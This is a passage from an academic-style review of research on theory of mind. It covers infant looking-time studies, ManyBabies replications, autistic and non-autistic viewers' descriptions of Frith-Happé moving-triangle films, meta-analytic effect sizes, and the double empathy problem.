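Surian and Geraci also tested 16 infants of about 11 months, who performed at chance. Only 7 of the 16 were right even when the triangle had seen everything, though they needed to know only the disc's real location to succeed. Something other than false belief must have made the task too hard for them, so the result doesn't show that infants this age understand goals but not yet beliefs.

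Even the older infants' success does not require a concept of belief, since registration, as Butterfill and Apperly describe it, would be enough. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that infants could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether an agent is knowledgeable or ignorant. When there are two boxes, an infant who expects an ignorant triangle to choose the wrong box will look at the empty box. The philosopher Zawidzki (2011) argues that success on such tests shows an enhanced teleological stance, not the attribution of beliefs.

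### Failed replications and ManyBabies

Many of these results have been hard to replicate. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of non-verbal test, and neither the anticipatory-looking results nor those from a test of spontaneous communication replicated. A manuscript in Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) reviews other failures. One overview covered 65 published and unpublished studies, some of them repeats of Surian and Geraci's experiment, and only a minority fully replicated the original results. Two laboratories also failed to replicate an influential 2007 study of two-year-olds, although some of its authors took part.

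In several of the failed studies, many children did not look ahead even in the introductory films, where the agent knew everything and the children only had to predict its goal. Where these children look cannot show what they think the agent believes.

ManyBabies tried to fix this with new films of a bear chasing a mouse through a forked tunnel. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The collaborators included sceptics as well as Baillargeon and Geraci, who had published some of the original positive results. As a first step before testing false beliefs, they tested whether viewers distinguish a bear that knows where the mouse is from one that does not.

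According to the full manuscript, which Zimmer reprints, viewers first saw four introductory films. The mouse then hid in one box and moved to the other. The bear either watched both moves or stood outside a door at the back and missed them. It then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds. Viewers who keep track of knowledge should look more at the exit near the mouse when the bear knows where the mouse is than when it does not.

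| Share of looking time at the exit near the mouse | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

These percentages come from the fitted statistical models. Adults behaved as predicted, but toddlers showed the opposite pattern, and the data were about 21 times as likely under a model that included a difference between the conditions as under one that didn't. The toddlers did predict goals. In the last introductory film, they spent about 62 per cent of their looking time on the correct exit.

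The toddlers looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant, which neither goal attribution nor the expected kind of mentalising explains. If they had attributed only a goal to the bear, they should have looked there equally in both conditions, because the bear's goal and the mouse's location were the same. The results therefore do not clearly show what they first suggest, a dissociation between attributing goals and attributing mental states in the same children.

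The researchers suggest several explanations, all after the fact. Toddlers may have found it too demanding to watch both animals. While the mouse changed boxes, they looked back and forth between the animals little more than once on average, compared with about two and a half times for adults. The film with the knowing bear also resembled the four before it, so toddlers may have grown bored. Or they may have understood that the bear was lost and looked at the mouse's exit because they expected the mouse to signal. The team had warned in advance that a negative result would not show that toddlers cannot track knowledge, because the films were designed to match later false-belief tests rather than to be as simple as possible.

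Researchers who credit infants with belief attribution can accept most of this. On the view that Kaltefleiter (2022) calls conceptual continuity, theory of mind is present from infancy, and young children fail tests because of the tests' other demands. A filmed test can also demand too much. Defenders can also cite evidence that anticipatory looking measures something real. Roby (2018) found that two-and-a-half-year-olds whose parents used more words such as "think" and "understand" did better on an anticipatory-looking test of false belief. Such talk also predicts how older children do on spoken tests. However, children who hear more of it may also have better language in general, which could have helped them on Roby's test because it was verbal.

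Further support comes from a study that measured toddlers' preferences rather than their predictions of an action. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers agents who opened boxes for a character that wanted a particular toy. If the agents had not seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one that opened the box where the toy used to be, although this did not help the character. The toddlers apparently judged the agents by their intentions. But in another ManyBabies study, reported by McMillan and colleagues, 37 laboratories failed to confirm a related preference, that infants prefer an agent that helps another to one that hinders it.

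### What the order of development supports

The size of the gap between understanding goals and understanding beliefs depends on which results are correct. If the 2010 evidence from seven-month-olds that Surian and Geraci cite is right, infants attribute beliefs at about the age they pass the barrier test, which leaves almost no gap to explain. If the early belief results are mistaken, the gap runs from the first year to about the age of four, when children pass the spoken tests. Doubts about infant mentalising therefore strengthen the case that children understand goals before beliefs.

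Even a three-year gap between passing goal tests and passing belief tests would be weak evidence that children use separate capacities for the two. Between infancy and the age of four, children also get better at remembering, dividing their attention and suppressing an obvious answer, so they may pass the belief tests later only because those tests demand more of these skills. Passing the goal tests first also fits Leslie's selection account.

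Comparing goals and beliefs at a single age, in the same films, would remove some of these differences. The ManyBabies study comes close, but its introductory films had fewer comings and goings than its test films. A fair comparison would need a goal film in which the bear leaves and returns and the mouse changes boxes, but the bear's action doesn't depend on what it has seen. If toddlers predicted the bear's action in that film but failed when its action depended on its knowledge, the complexity of the events could not explain the failure.

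## Autistic people's descriptions of moving triangles

Unlike infants, most older children and adults can say what they see. Since 2000, psychologists have asked many autistic people to describe films of two moving triangles, usually the Frith-Happé animations. Abell, Happé and Frith (2000) introduced these films in *Do triangles play tricks?*, partly because false-belief tests also depend on language, memory and self-control. The films contain no words, and nobody tells viewers beforehand that a triangle wants or feels anything.

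### The films and their scoring

The set has twelve test films, each 34 to 45 seconds long, and three practice films. A big red triangle and a small blue one move about the screen. In the four random films, they float or bounce in straight lines like billiard balls, and neither responds to the other. The four goal-directed films show chasing, fighting, dancing and leading. *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients* calls the leading film "following". Heider and Simmel's viewers, too, easily saw a chase as one shape leading another. In the four mentalising films, one triangle coaxes, mocks, seduces or surprises the other.

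In some studies, viewers also have to sort the films into the three kinds. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* (Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions these viewers use. In a goal-directed film, the triangles direct actions at each other to achieve specific goals. In a mentalising film, one triangle manipulates the other's emotions and thoughts. In the coaxing film, for example, the red triangle tries to persuade the reluctant blue one to go out.

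Viewers describe each film aloud, and raters give each description two scores. One, the intentionality score, runs from 0 to 5 and depends mainly on the verbs. The examples below come from *Windows to the Social Mind* (2025), a study of autistic and non-autistic Spanish speakers.

| Intentionality score | What the description attributes to a triangle | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement without a purpose | floating |
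| 1 | A purposeful action on its own | walking, swimming |
| 2 | A purposeful action together with the other triangle | fighting, following |
| 3 | A response to what the other triangle does | chasing, holding |
| 4 | A response to the other triangle's mental state | encouraging, discussing |
| 5 | An attempt to change the other triangle's mental state | convincing, cheating |

A high score is desirable only for a mentalising film. Someone who says that the triangles in a random film are cheating each other scores 5 but has misunderstood the film. Raters therefore also score appropriateness, which is how well the description fits the story the designers intended, from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3, depending on the study. In *Windows to the Social Mind*, a description of the coaxing film gets the full 2 points only if it conveys both that the blue triangle is reluctant and that the red triangle is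 trying to persuade it.

Here are two invented descriptions of that film.

- "The big triangle pushed the little one out of the door." Pushing is something one triangle does to another's body, so the intentionality score is 2 or 3. The description captures part of the story and earns 1 point for appropriateness.
- "The little one is pretending to be asleep so that it can trick the big one." This describes an attempt to change what the big triangle thinks, so the intentionality score is 5. But it leaves out both the reluctance and the persuasion, so its appropriateness score is at or near the bottom.

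A researcher who only counted mental-state words would rate the speaker who mentions pretending as better at mentalising, even though the speaker who mentions pushing described the story more accurately.

### Mental states that do not fit the film

Abell and colleagues showed the films to autistic children of lower measured ability, children with moderate learning disabilities, typically developing children, and adults. The children with learning disabilities were a useful comparison because a general difficulty with the task should have affected them too. According to *Windows to the Social Mind*, the autistic children performed normally on standard false-belief tests but did worse on the mentalising films than both other groups of children. They talked about mental states, but often ones that did not fit what was happening.

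Fulvia Castelli and colleagues (2002) compared film descriptions from ten autistic and ten non-autistic adults, whose brains they also scanned. The autistic adults gave fewer and less accurate mental-state descriptions of the mentalising films, but described the random and goal-directed films as accurately as the non-autistic adults did. This is what we would expect if autism impairs mentalising but spares goal attribution. However, with only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference on the goal-directed films, especially since most people find those films easy.

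Salter, Seigal and colleagues also studied autistic children in *Can autistic children read the mind of an animated triangle?* (2008). The practical lesson, according to a summary on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour therapists, is that a child who can say "he thinks" may still not understand the story.

In *Exploring the building blocks of social cognition*, Zwickel, White and colleagues (2010) examined how much of the process is intact. They tracked the eyes of 19 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults of similar age and intelligence. Both groups looked at the triangles for longer in the mentalising films than in the others. In a second experiment, a dot appeared on one side of the red triangle, and viewers pressed a left or right button. The triangle's left was sometimes the viewer's right. Both groups spontaneously took the triangle's point of view. *The role of potential agents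 in making spatial perspective taking social* describes earlier experiments in which non-autistic viewers did this when the triangles seemed to interact but not when they moved at random. The autistic adults therefore probably saw the triangle as an agent too.

But their descriptions were less accurate. According to The Transmitter's *Animated theory*, a news report on the study, they tended to attribute intentions to triangles that were only floating or moving in straight lines. In the mentalising films, they used mental-state language "indiscriminately", as the researchers put it.

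These descriptions count against the simplest version of the two-capacity view. People who understood goals but had no concept of a mental state should have described the coaxing film as pushing or following. Many autistic viewers instead mentioned mental states but chose the wrong ones. They may have trouble working out which mental state would make a triangle move as it did. In terms of inverse planning, they would be considering the right kind of explanation but misjudging how likely each one makes the movement. Another possibility is that some autistic people have learned to talk about thoughts and feelings without firmly grasping when the words apply.

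The eye movements are less informative than they seem. Roux and colleagues (2013), whose work *Windows to the Social Mind* summarises, measured the films and found that the triangles in the mentalising ones move less and stay closer together, which alone might make people look at them for longer. Looking still differed between the films after they allowed for the motion, but a viewer who looks at two triangles for longer may not realise that one is coaxing the other.

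### Difficulty with a chase

Ami Klin, in *Attributing social meaning to ambiguous visual stimuli* (2000), showed Heider and Simmel's film to 20 people with autism, 20 with Asperger syndrome and 20 typically developing people. All were adolescents or adults with IQs in the normal range. He called the procedure the Social Attribution Task and scored their accounts of the film on seven measures of social understanding. Both clinical groups did much worse than the typically developing group on all seven. They mentioned about a quarter of the social elements in the story and rarely used relevant words for mental states, and a third of what they attributed to the shapes had nothing to do with the plot. When Klin told them more about the nature of the cartoon, the people with Asperger syndrome improved slightly more than those with autism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because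 both clinical groups did worse on every measure, these results are not evidence that they found goals easier to attribute than mental states.

Bowler and Thommen (2000), in *Attribution of mechanical and social causality to animated displays*, found signs of a problem with attributing goals themselves. They first showed films lasting a second or two to ten autistic children and two comparison groups of ten. In some films, a black square hit a grey square and set it moving. In others, the grey square moved off before the black one reached it. Seven of the autistic children described the two kinds of film differently, as did eight of the children of the same age and seven of those of the same verbal mental age. One autistic child said that the black square was chasing the grey one.

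Bowler and Thommen then showed a 90-second version of Heider and Simmel's film to 11 autistic children, whose average age was about ten and a half. The three comparison groups each had 11 typically developing children, matched with the autistic children on age, verbal mental age, or both. The children watched once in silence and then described the film as it played again.

| Average number per child | Autistic | Same age | Same verbal age | Same age and verbal age |
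|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that one shape acts on another | 2.09 | 3.91 | 3.55 | 3.91 |
| Such statements about the fight | 1.27 | 1.73 | 1.55 | 2.09 |
| Such statements about the chase | 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Uses of "think" or "know" | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Uses of "want" | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Hardly any child in any group used words for mental states, so the equal numbers in the last two rows are not evidence that autistic children mentalise normally. The striking difference is in the chase, where autistic children described one shape acting on another less than a fifth as often as the other children did. For the fight, they gave such descriptions reliably less often only when compared with the children matched on both age and verbal age. The shapes touch in a fight, but to see a chase, a child has to relate the movements of shapes that are some distance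 apart.

Bowler and Thommen concluded that autism impairs the ability to interpret behaviour as goal-directed, which is the action level in Leslie's theory. Leslie had placed the difficulty at the next level up, in understanding attitudes. If Bowler and Thommen are right, autistic people are not a clear example of attributing goals without attributing mental states, because they already have difficulty attributing goals.

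That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The gap appears against all three comparison groups, but each comparison involves the same 11 autistic children, so an unusual sample could have produced all three results. The scoring also required children to name the shape that an action was directed at. A child who said only that the big triangle was running would not have received credit for describing a chase, even if she had seen which shape it was after. The autistic children produced more statements than the other groups, about 22 each compared with 16 to 18, but many of theirs simply noted that a shape was there.

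Bowler and Thommen considered several explanations for such answers. The children may have dropped parts of sentences to keep up with the film, or had trouble shifting their attention between shapes. They may also have seen no need to describe a chase that the experimenter could also see, though Bowler and Thommen thought this unlikely in children who often misjudge what a listener knows. Since autistic children could distinguish the two kinds of brief film, they may instead find it difficult to follow a long, busy scene while talking about it.

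### Acting on a body and acting on a mind

The Frith-Happé films improve on Heider and Simmel's by presenting goal-directed and mentalising scenes separately, but the two kinds of scene also differ in other ways. A viewer can recognise a chase within a few seconds, whereas recognising coaxing requires her to connect the red triangle's efforts with the blue triangle's earlier reluctance. Non-autistic people also find the mentalising films harder to describe. In *Windows to the Social Mind*, the average appropriateness score across all participants was 1.6 out of 2 for the goal-directed films and 1.1 for the mentalising ones. Among the 1,492 non-autistic Danish adolescents whom Andersen and colleagues tested, the averages were 9.2 and 6.8 out of 12. Weaker attention or memory alone could therefore widen the gap between autistic and non-autistic people on the mentalising films.

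Even with the difficulty matched, the films would not quite separate goals from mental states. They contrast acting on a body with acting on a mind. A viewer may say that the fleeing triangle in a chase is frightened, which attributes a mental state to a character in a goal-directed film. Coaxing has a goal that involves no minds, which is to get the blue triangle through the door. An observer using only the teleological stance could identify that goal, but could not explain why the red triangle persuades instead of pushing, since persuasion is an efficient way to move something only if the thing has a will of its own. A mentalising film therefore also requires the viewer to attribute a goal, and that goal is about someone else's mind.

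In the coaxing film, neither triangle needs to have a false belief. The full answer is that one triangle is unwilling and the other is trying to change its mind. Baron-Cohen separates simple desires from the rest of theory of mind, so on his account an autistic viewer might well see that the blue triangle does not want to go out. The surprising film, by contrast, depends on what one of the triangles does not expect. An average over the four mentalising films combines these demands, so it cannot show whether a viewer has trouble with desires, with beliefs, or with seeing how one triangle tries to influence the other. Similarly, the intentionality scale has no obvious place for a description in which a lone triangle wrongly thinks the door is locked, because its two highest scores are for descriptions of responding to another's mind or trying to change it.

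Ordinary viewers sometimes sort the films differently from the designers. In Andersen and colleagues' study, 67 per cent of all the adolescents put one of the four goal-directed films in the mentalising category, and 27 per cent put another there. If viewers see mental interaction in the goal-directed films, those films are a poor test of goal attribution alone. Researchers who subtract the score for one type of film from the score for the other may then underestimate a difficulty in attributing mental states.

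The evidence for a selective impairment also depends on whether autistic and non-autistic people differ more on the mentalising films than on the other films. In *Windows to the Social Mind*, 15 autistic children aged about 10 to 13 scored 0.83 for appropriateness on the mentalising films, while 20 typically developing children scored 1.14. Autistic and non-autistic young adults scored about the same. But the difference between autistic and non-autistic participants did not vary reliably with the type of film, so the children's lower score is not good evidence of a special problem with mentalising. The autistic children also gave shorter descriptions of these films, and a short description is less likely to mention both the reluctance and the persuasion.

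Andersen and colleagues found almost the reverse of Castelli's pattern. The 54 autistic adolescents described the goal-directed films slightly less appropriately than the other participants did (8.7 against 9.2 out of 12), but described the mentalising films almost equally appropriately (6.7 against 6.8). Their intentionality scores were also reliably lower only for the goal-directed films, but the gap was 0.48 points for those films and 0.56 for the mentalising films. Two gaps of such similar size don't show a special problem with goals. All the differences were small, and the autistic adolescents who agreed to a long assessment were probably more able than many others. Across the pooled studies, autistic people do somewhat worse on the control films too.

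### Describing and understanding

Someone may understand the coaxing film and still describe it badly, as often happened with the mentalising films in Andersen and colleagues' study of adolescents. Between 73 and 97 per cent of the adolescents correctly sorted each of these films as a mental interaction, but only 33 to 60 per cent described it in a way that earned an intentionality score of 4 or 5. Many evidently saw that one triangle was influencing the other's thoughts or feelings but described this in plainer verbs. A low intentionality score is therefore weak evidence that a viewer has not mentalised.

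Some evidence suggests that language does not explain the whole difference in autism. The deficits Klin found were unrelated to verbal IQ. In a 2013 study in *Research in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, high-functioning autistic children were less inclined to see social meaning and intention in moving shapes. Adjusting for verbal IQ and the number of clauses the children produced did not change this result.

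Yet verbal IQ may miss the language skills that matter here. *Judging meaning* tested autistic and non-autistic adults on the triangle films, grammar, awkward dialogue and drawing inferences from stories. All the scores reflected a common factor to a similar degree. A grammar test has little to do with inferring mental states, so the researchers doubted that this factor was theory of mind. They also found no evidence of an isolated difficulty with theory of mind.

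Studies using multiple-choice questions, which reduce the need to speak, have had mixed results. Sarah White and colleagues (2011) found that 16 autistic adults were worse than 15 non-autistic adults both at sorting the films and at choosing the triangles' feelings from a list. Andersen and colleagues' autistic adolescents sorted the mentalising films as well as the comparison group but chose fewer correct feelings (4.6 out of 8, compared with 5.3), so recognising that a film involves mental states is evidently easier than identifying them. In *Intention Perception in High Functioning People with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2011), 14 autistic people and 14 non-autistic people of similar age and verbal IQ chose labels such as chasing, fighting and flirting for displays based on real human movement. The two groups were equally accurate, even though flirting is much like the seducing in the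 Frith-Happé films, but with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference.

In all these studies, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the people who made the film. In The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels*, one researcher asks "who is to say what is correct or incorrect with these animations?" She and her colleagues had analysed how 1,049 non-autistic adults judged ten of the films. Nearly all the viewers agreed that some were not social, such as one in which the triangles move like billiard balls, but their judgements of other films did not always match the researchers' labels.

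Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic people make triangle animations. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the mental states in the autistic people's animations than in those by other non-autistic people. Autistic people may therefore do worse on the standard films partly because autistic and non-autistic people find each other's way of moving harder to read. This explains less well why the autistic adults in Zwickel and colleagues' study saw intentions in triangles that moved like billiard balls, because the animators had not tried to express any mental state in those films.

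## How large and how specific the difference in autism is

Most studies of autistic people and moving triangles were small, which helps to explain why they disagree. Wilson's meta-analysis (2021), *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people*, combined the results of 33 papers in which 1,530 autistic and 1,569 non-autistic people had watched the Frith-Happé animations. It gave more weight to the more precise results. Viewers were scored on how appropriately they described the films or, in some papers, on how many films they correctly sorted as random, goal-directed or mentalising.

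The papers used different scales, so Wilson converted each gap into Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. On an IQ test it is 15 points, so a g of 0.35 is like a gap of about 5 IQ points, and a g of 0.62 is like a gap of about 9. A minus sign means the autistic group scored lower.

| Films | Gap (g) | 95% interval | Chance that a random non-autistic person outscores a random autistic person |
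|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.35 | −0.51 to −0.19 | 60% |
| Goal-directed | −0.35 | −0.48 to −0.22 | 60% |
| Mentalising | −0.62 | −0.74 to −0.50 | 67% |

The last column assumes that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. When we pick one person from each group, the difference between their scores varies √2 times as much as a single score. We divide the gap by √2 and look up how much of a standard bell curve lies below the result. For the mentalising films, 0.62 divided by 1.41 is 0.44, and 67 per cent of the curve lies below that point. This is the chance that the non-autistic person scores higher, and it would be 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. On the same assumption, about 27 per cent of autistic people do better on the mentalising films than the average non-autistic person.

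Castelli and colleagues' small 2002 study of autistic adults found a gap of −5.75 standard deviations on the mentalising films, far larger than any later study has found. A gap that size would be equivalent to 86 points on an IQ test and would mean that practically every non-autistic person outscored every autistic one.

Wilson's estimates allow for differences in verbal ability between the groups, and the gaps were similar for children and adults. The estimates apply mainly to autistic people of roughly average intelligence. Wilson left out the autistic children in Abell and colleagues' original study, whose average IQ was 74, because no other study had tested a comparable group. The gaps may differ among autistic people with intellectual disabilities.

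### Correcting for small studies

Even the pooled figures may be too large, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if its result is striking. Suppose the true gap is 0.3. A study with ten people in each group will reach statistical significance only if it finds a gap of about 0.94 or more, three times the true size. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 0.28 is enough. If researchers publish only significant results, the published small studies will overstate the gap.

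Wilson looked for this by adding a term to the statistical model, equal to one divided by the sample size. The term gets closer to zero as studies get larger, so setting it to zero estimates the gap in an unlimited sample. Smaller studies did tend to find larger gaps. After the correction, the gap on the goal-directed films was about −0.20 (interval −0.40 to 0.01), so there may be hardly any gap on those films. The gap on the mentalising films was larger by 0.23 (interval 0.09 to 0.37), which makes it about 0.43. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen non-autistic person has a 62 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen autistic person.

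The extra gap of 0.23 is close to the uncorrected figure of 0.27, but the correction could hardly have changed it, because it lowers the gaps for all three types of film by the same amount. Most of the small drop came from removing one study with unusual results. The extra gap could still be exaggerated if researchers were especially keen to publish small studies that found a large gap on the mentalising films. Small studies can also find larger gaps for reasons unrelated to publication, such as recruiting people with more marked difficulties.

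### What is left of "selective"

More than half of the uncorrected mentalising gap also appears on the films that involve no mentalising, so much of it cannot be due to a specific difficulty with understanding minds. The claim of a selective impairment therefore depends on the additional gap of 0.27 (interval 0.14 to 0.41) on the mentalising films.

Autistic people fell as far behind on the random films, in which nothing has a goal, as on the goal-directed films. Difficulty with goals is therefore probably not what causes the gap on a film of a chase, for example. The cause may be difficulty perceiving movement or combining many small events into one story. Wilson cites another meta-analysis in which autistic people were behind by 0.30 on tests of motion perception that had nothing to do with mental states. If we treat the random films as the baseline, autistic people have no additional trouble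 with goals and a little additional trouble with mental states. Theories of two capacities predict this pattern, although the effect is far smaller than their supporters once believed.

A general difficulty might still produce the extra gap, because the mentalising films are harder. Suppose that autistic people have no special problem with minds, but are on average 0.7 standard deviations lower in one ability, such as working out a story from movement, that affects scores on both kinds of film. If this ability correlates at 0.9 with the mentalising scores and at only 0.5 with the goal scores (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfect agreement), the gaps will be 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, which are almost exactly the gaps that Wilson found.

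The example also implies that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Wilson found a correlation of 0.66 between scores on the control films and the mentalising films, in data from almost 200 autistic and non-autistic adults. The interval ran from 0.43 to 0.89, so 0.45 is barely inside it. To produce both the observed gaps and a correlation of 0.66, the mentalising scores would have to correlate with the general ability at more than 1, which is impossible. A single general difficulty could therefore explain the results only if some of the estimates are far from the true values.

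As Wilson points out in arguing that the films make overlapping demands, people who describe a chase well also tend to describe coaxing well. This correlation does not show that there is only one capacity, because we would also expect it if working out what a triangle thinks requires first working out what it is trying to do, or if both tasks depend on attention and a good command of language.

The extra gap on mentalising films also partly reflects differences between the people in different studies, because about a third of the papers used only those films. *Judging meaning*, which Wilson wrote with Dorothy Bishop and later included in the meta-analysis, avoids this problem by comparing the films within one large sample. In it, 71 autistic and 120 non-autistic adults typed descriptions of five mentalising films and four goal-directed ones. The autistic group scored 0.24 standard deviations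 lower on the mentalising films and 0.23 lower on the goal-directed films, and both intervals included zero. Among the 55 autistic participants who also met the criteria of a standard observational assessment, the gaps were 0.36 and 0.25.

These autistic adults did have trouble with communication. They scored 1.25 standard deviations below the non-autistic adults on a test of what speakers in short cartoon conversations were implying. However, typing answers at a computer may have been easier for them than describing the films to an experimenter. The autistic group also included 45 women, unusually many for this kind of research, and women did considerably better on the films than men. In the largest sample in the meta-analysis, from a European brain-imaging project, autistic and non-autistic people also did not clearly differ in how they judged the films.

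An average gap can hide large differences among autistic people. If a quarter of them had an extra difficulty of about 1.1 standard deviations with the mentalising films and the rest had none, the average extra gap would be about 0.27. Wilson calls this kind of explanation speculative, but cites a large study that found difficulties with mentalising in only some subgroups of autistic people. If so, the term "selective impairment" might fit only a minority of autistic people. It is also unclear how much even a real difference on these films matters in daily life, since a 2019 review by Gernsbacher and Yergeau found limited evidence that mentalising tests predict everyday social skills.

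### When autistic people make the films

A non-autistic graphic artist designed the standard animations. A low score might therefore mean that autistic people have trouble understanding mental states, or only that they have trouble understanding how non-autistic people express them through movement. Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, separated these possibilities by asking both autistic and non-autistic adults to make animations.

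The film-makers used magnets under a table to move two cardboard triangles around on top of it while a camera recorded from above. They had to show coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising, and had a minute before each film to plan it and explain their plan. Several months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ watched 48 of the films, half of them made by autistic people. Nobody saw their own films. After each film, the viewers rated how well each of the four words described it, on a scale from 1 to 50. Their accuracy score was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three. For example, someone who gave a coaxing film 30 for coaxing and an average of 20 for the other words scored 10.

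The averages below follow from the means and differences that Edey and colleagues report.

| Viewers | Films by non-autistic people | Films by autistic people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Autistic adults | 5.9 | 5.4 |

The standard test corresponds to the first column, where autistic viewers scored 2.5 points lower than non-autistic viewers. With the films by autistic people, the two groups scored almost the same. Non-autistic viewers did much better with films from their own group, by 0.66 standard deviations, while autistic viewers did about equally well with both sets of films.

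Something about the autistic film-makers' movements evidently made their films harder for non-autistic viewers to interpret. Their intentions do not seem to have been the problem, because in a follow-up study other non-autistic people understood the plans equally well whether an autistic or a non-autistic person had described them.

The evidence is not strong, however. The two groups differed in how much the film-maker affected their scores, but this difference only just reached statistical significance. The films by autistic people may also have been less clear to everyone, since autistic viewers did no better with them than with the others. A test on which everyone does badly is poor at distinguishing between groups, so the near-equal scores in the second column of the table are weak evidence that autistic and non-autistic people are equally good at understanding mental states.

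### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton argued in 2012 that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people are a "double empathy problem", in which the two groups have different experiences and ways of communicating, and each has trouble understanding the other. On his account, the difficulty lies in the relationship between the groups rather than in a deficit on one side. Edey and colleagues' results support the prediction that non-autistic people misread autistic people. But the account also predicts that autistic people understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people, and the autistic viewers in the study did not.

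Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the experiment in two countries and added films of actions that do not involve mental states. They tested 97 adults: 25 autistic and 24 non-autistic in Britain, and 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic in Japan. Participants moved two triangles on a touchscreen to show arguing, surprising and teasing, which involve mental states, and following, searching and dancing, which do not. On average three or four months later, each participant rated 144 films from all four groups. For each film, they gave each of the six words a score from 0 to 100, and their accuracy was the score for the right word minus the average score for the others.

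In Britain, non-autistic viewers were about 7 points less accurate with mental-state films made by autistic people than with those made by non-autistic people. The interval ran from about 16 points worse to 1 point better, so this result alone is only suggestive. An analysis of all the films gave firmer evidence, with a disadvantage of about 9 points for the mental-state films and 6 for the others. The difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance. British autistic viewers again had no reliable advantage with films from their own group.

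Non-autistic viewers had roughly as much trouble with an autistic person's film of following (goal-directed) as with a film of teasing (mentalising). This similarity is the most important result for whether attributing goals is separate from attributing mental states. It suggests a problem with reading movement in general, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not reflect true differences in mentalising. Such a mismatch could help explain why autistic people do worse on the standard goal-directed films as well as the mentalising ones, but it does not obviously explain the extra gap on the mentalising films.

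In Japan, the estimated disadvantage for autistic people's mental-state films was close to zero, and the two groups of viewers were about equally accurate. But the interval, from 9 points worse to 9 points better, easily includes the British result. With about 25 people in each group, the study does not establish that the countries differ in this respect.

The researchers suggested three possible explanations for the difference, if it is real, but only after seeing the results. Japanese autistic people may put more effort into hiding their autistic traits, and may have moved the triangles as they thought other people would. Autistic and non-autistic people in Japan may also communicate in more similar ways. Finally, familiarity with animated characters may make triangles easier to interpret, which would fit the unexpected finding that Japanese autistic adults were more accurate than both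 British groups. The researchers doubt that this reflects better social understanding in everyday life, because most studies find higher rates of autism diagnosis in Japan than in Britain, and the two autistic groups scored very similarly on a questionnaire about autistic traits.

The comparison between countries has other problems. The Japanese team recruited autistic people through clinics, while the British team used mailing lists and advertisements. The British autistic participants were on average seven years older than the non-autistic ones, though further analyses suggested that age did not explain the main results. In Japan the autistic group had a lower average IQ than the non-autistic group, which makes its equal accuracy more surprising.

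### Jerk and similarity of movement

Researchers have tried to identify what it is about the movements that causes the mismatch, and have concentrated on jerk. Velocity is how quickly position changes, acceleration is how quickly velocity changes, and jerk is how quickly acceleration changes. In mathematical terms it is the third derivative of position with respect to time:

jerk = d³x/dt³

Edey and colleagues found that autistic film-makers moved the triangles with about the same average speed and acceleration as non-autistic film-makers, but with more jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that lurches forward has more jerk than one that pulls away smoothly, even if both reach the same speed in the same time.

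According to the movement-similarity hypothesis, people interpret others' movements partly by relating them to their own. Someone who would tease by making small, smooth approaches may not recognise teasing in a series of sudden darts. To test this, researchers compare the average jerk in a film with that in the viewer's own film of the same word, and treat a smaller difference as greater similarity. Edey and colleagues did not make this comparison for individual viewers, so their finding that autistic people's films were jerkier does not show that jerk caused the misunderstanding.

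Schuster and colleagues did compare the films' jerk with the viewers' own in their 2021 experiment with people from the general population. Viewers were more accurate when a film's jerk was closer to their own, but the effect was small. When the difference in jerk was one standard deviation larger, accuracy on the mental-state films was about 0.4 points lower. By comparison, viewers scored about 2.5 points lower on the mental-state films than on the others. Apart from this difference, more jerk made mental-state films harder to identify but films of fighting easier, presumably because people expect a fight to be abrupt.

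In an exploratory analysis, the researchers predicted how accurately viewers would identify a film from ten of its features, including speed, the shape of the paths and whether it showed a mental state. These features explained 37 per cent of the variation in accuracy among films held out to test the model. Films that differ in what the triangles are supposed to be thinking also differ in how the triangles move, and viewers' scores depend on both.

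In the 2025 results, autistic people's films had no more jerk on average in either country, although in Britain the amount of jerk varied more from one autistic film-maker to another. British viewers, both autistic and non-autistic, were again somewhat more accurate with movements like their own. Japanese viewers showed no such effect. Because British non-autistic people had trouble with autistic people's films even though those films were no jerkier on average, a general difference in jerk cannot be the whole explanation.

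The greater variety among British autistic film-makers may explain why autistic viewers do not have an advantage with films made by other autistic people. If autistic people differ from one another as much as they differ from non-autistic people, they have no shared style of movement to recognise. Edey and colleagues had already suggested this, and also that autistic people may learn to read both styles because they spend their lives among people who move differently from them. Schuster and colleagues propose that autistic people may have many ways of thinking and moving instead of one. That would explain the results, but it would mean giving up the original prediction that autistic people understand one another especially well.

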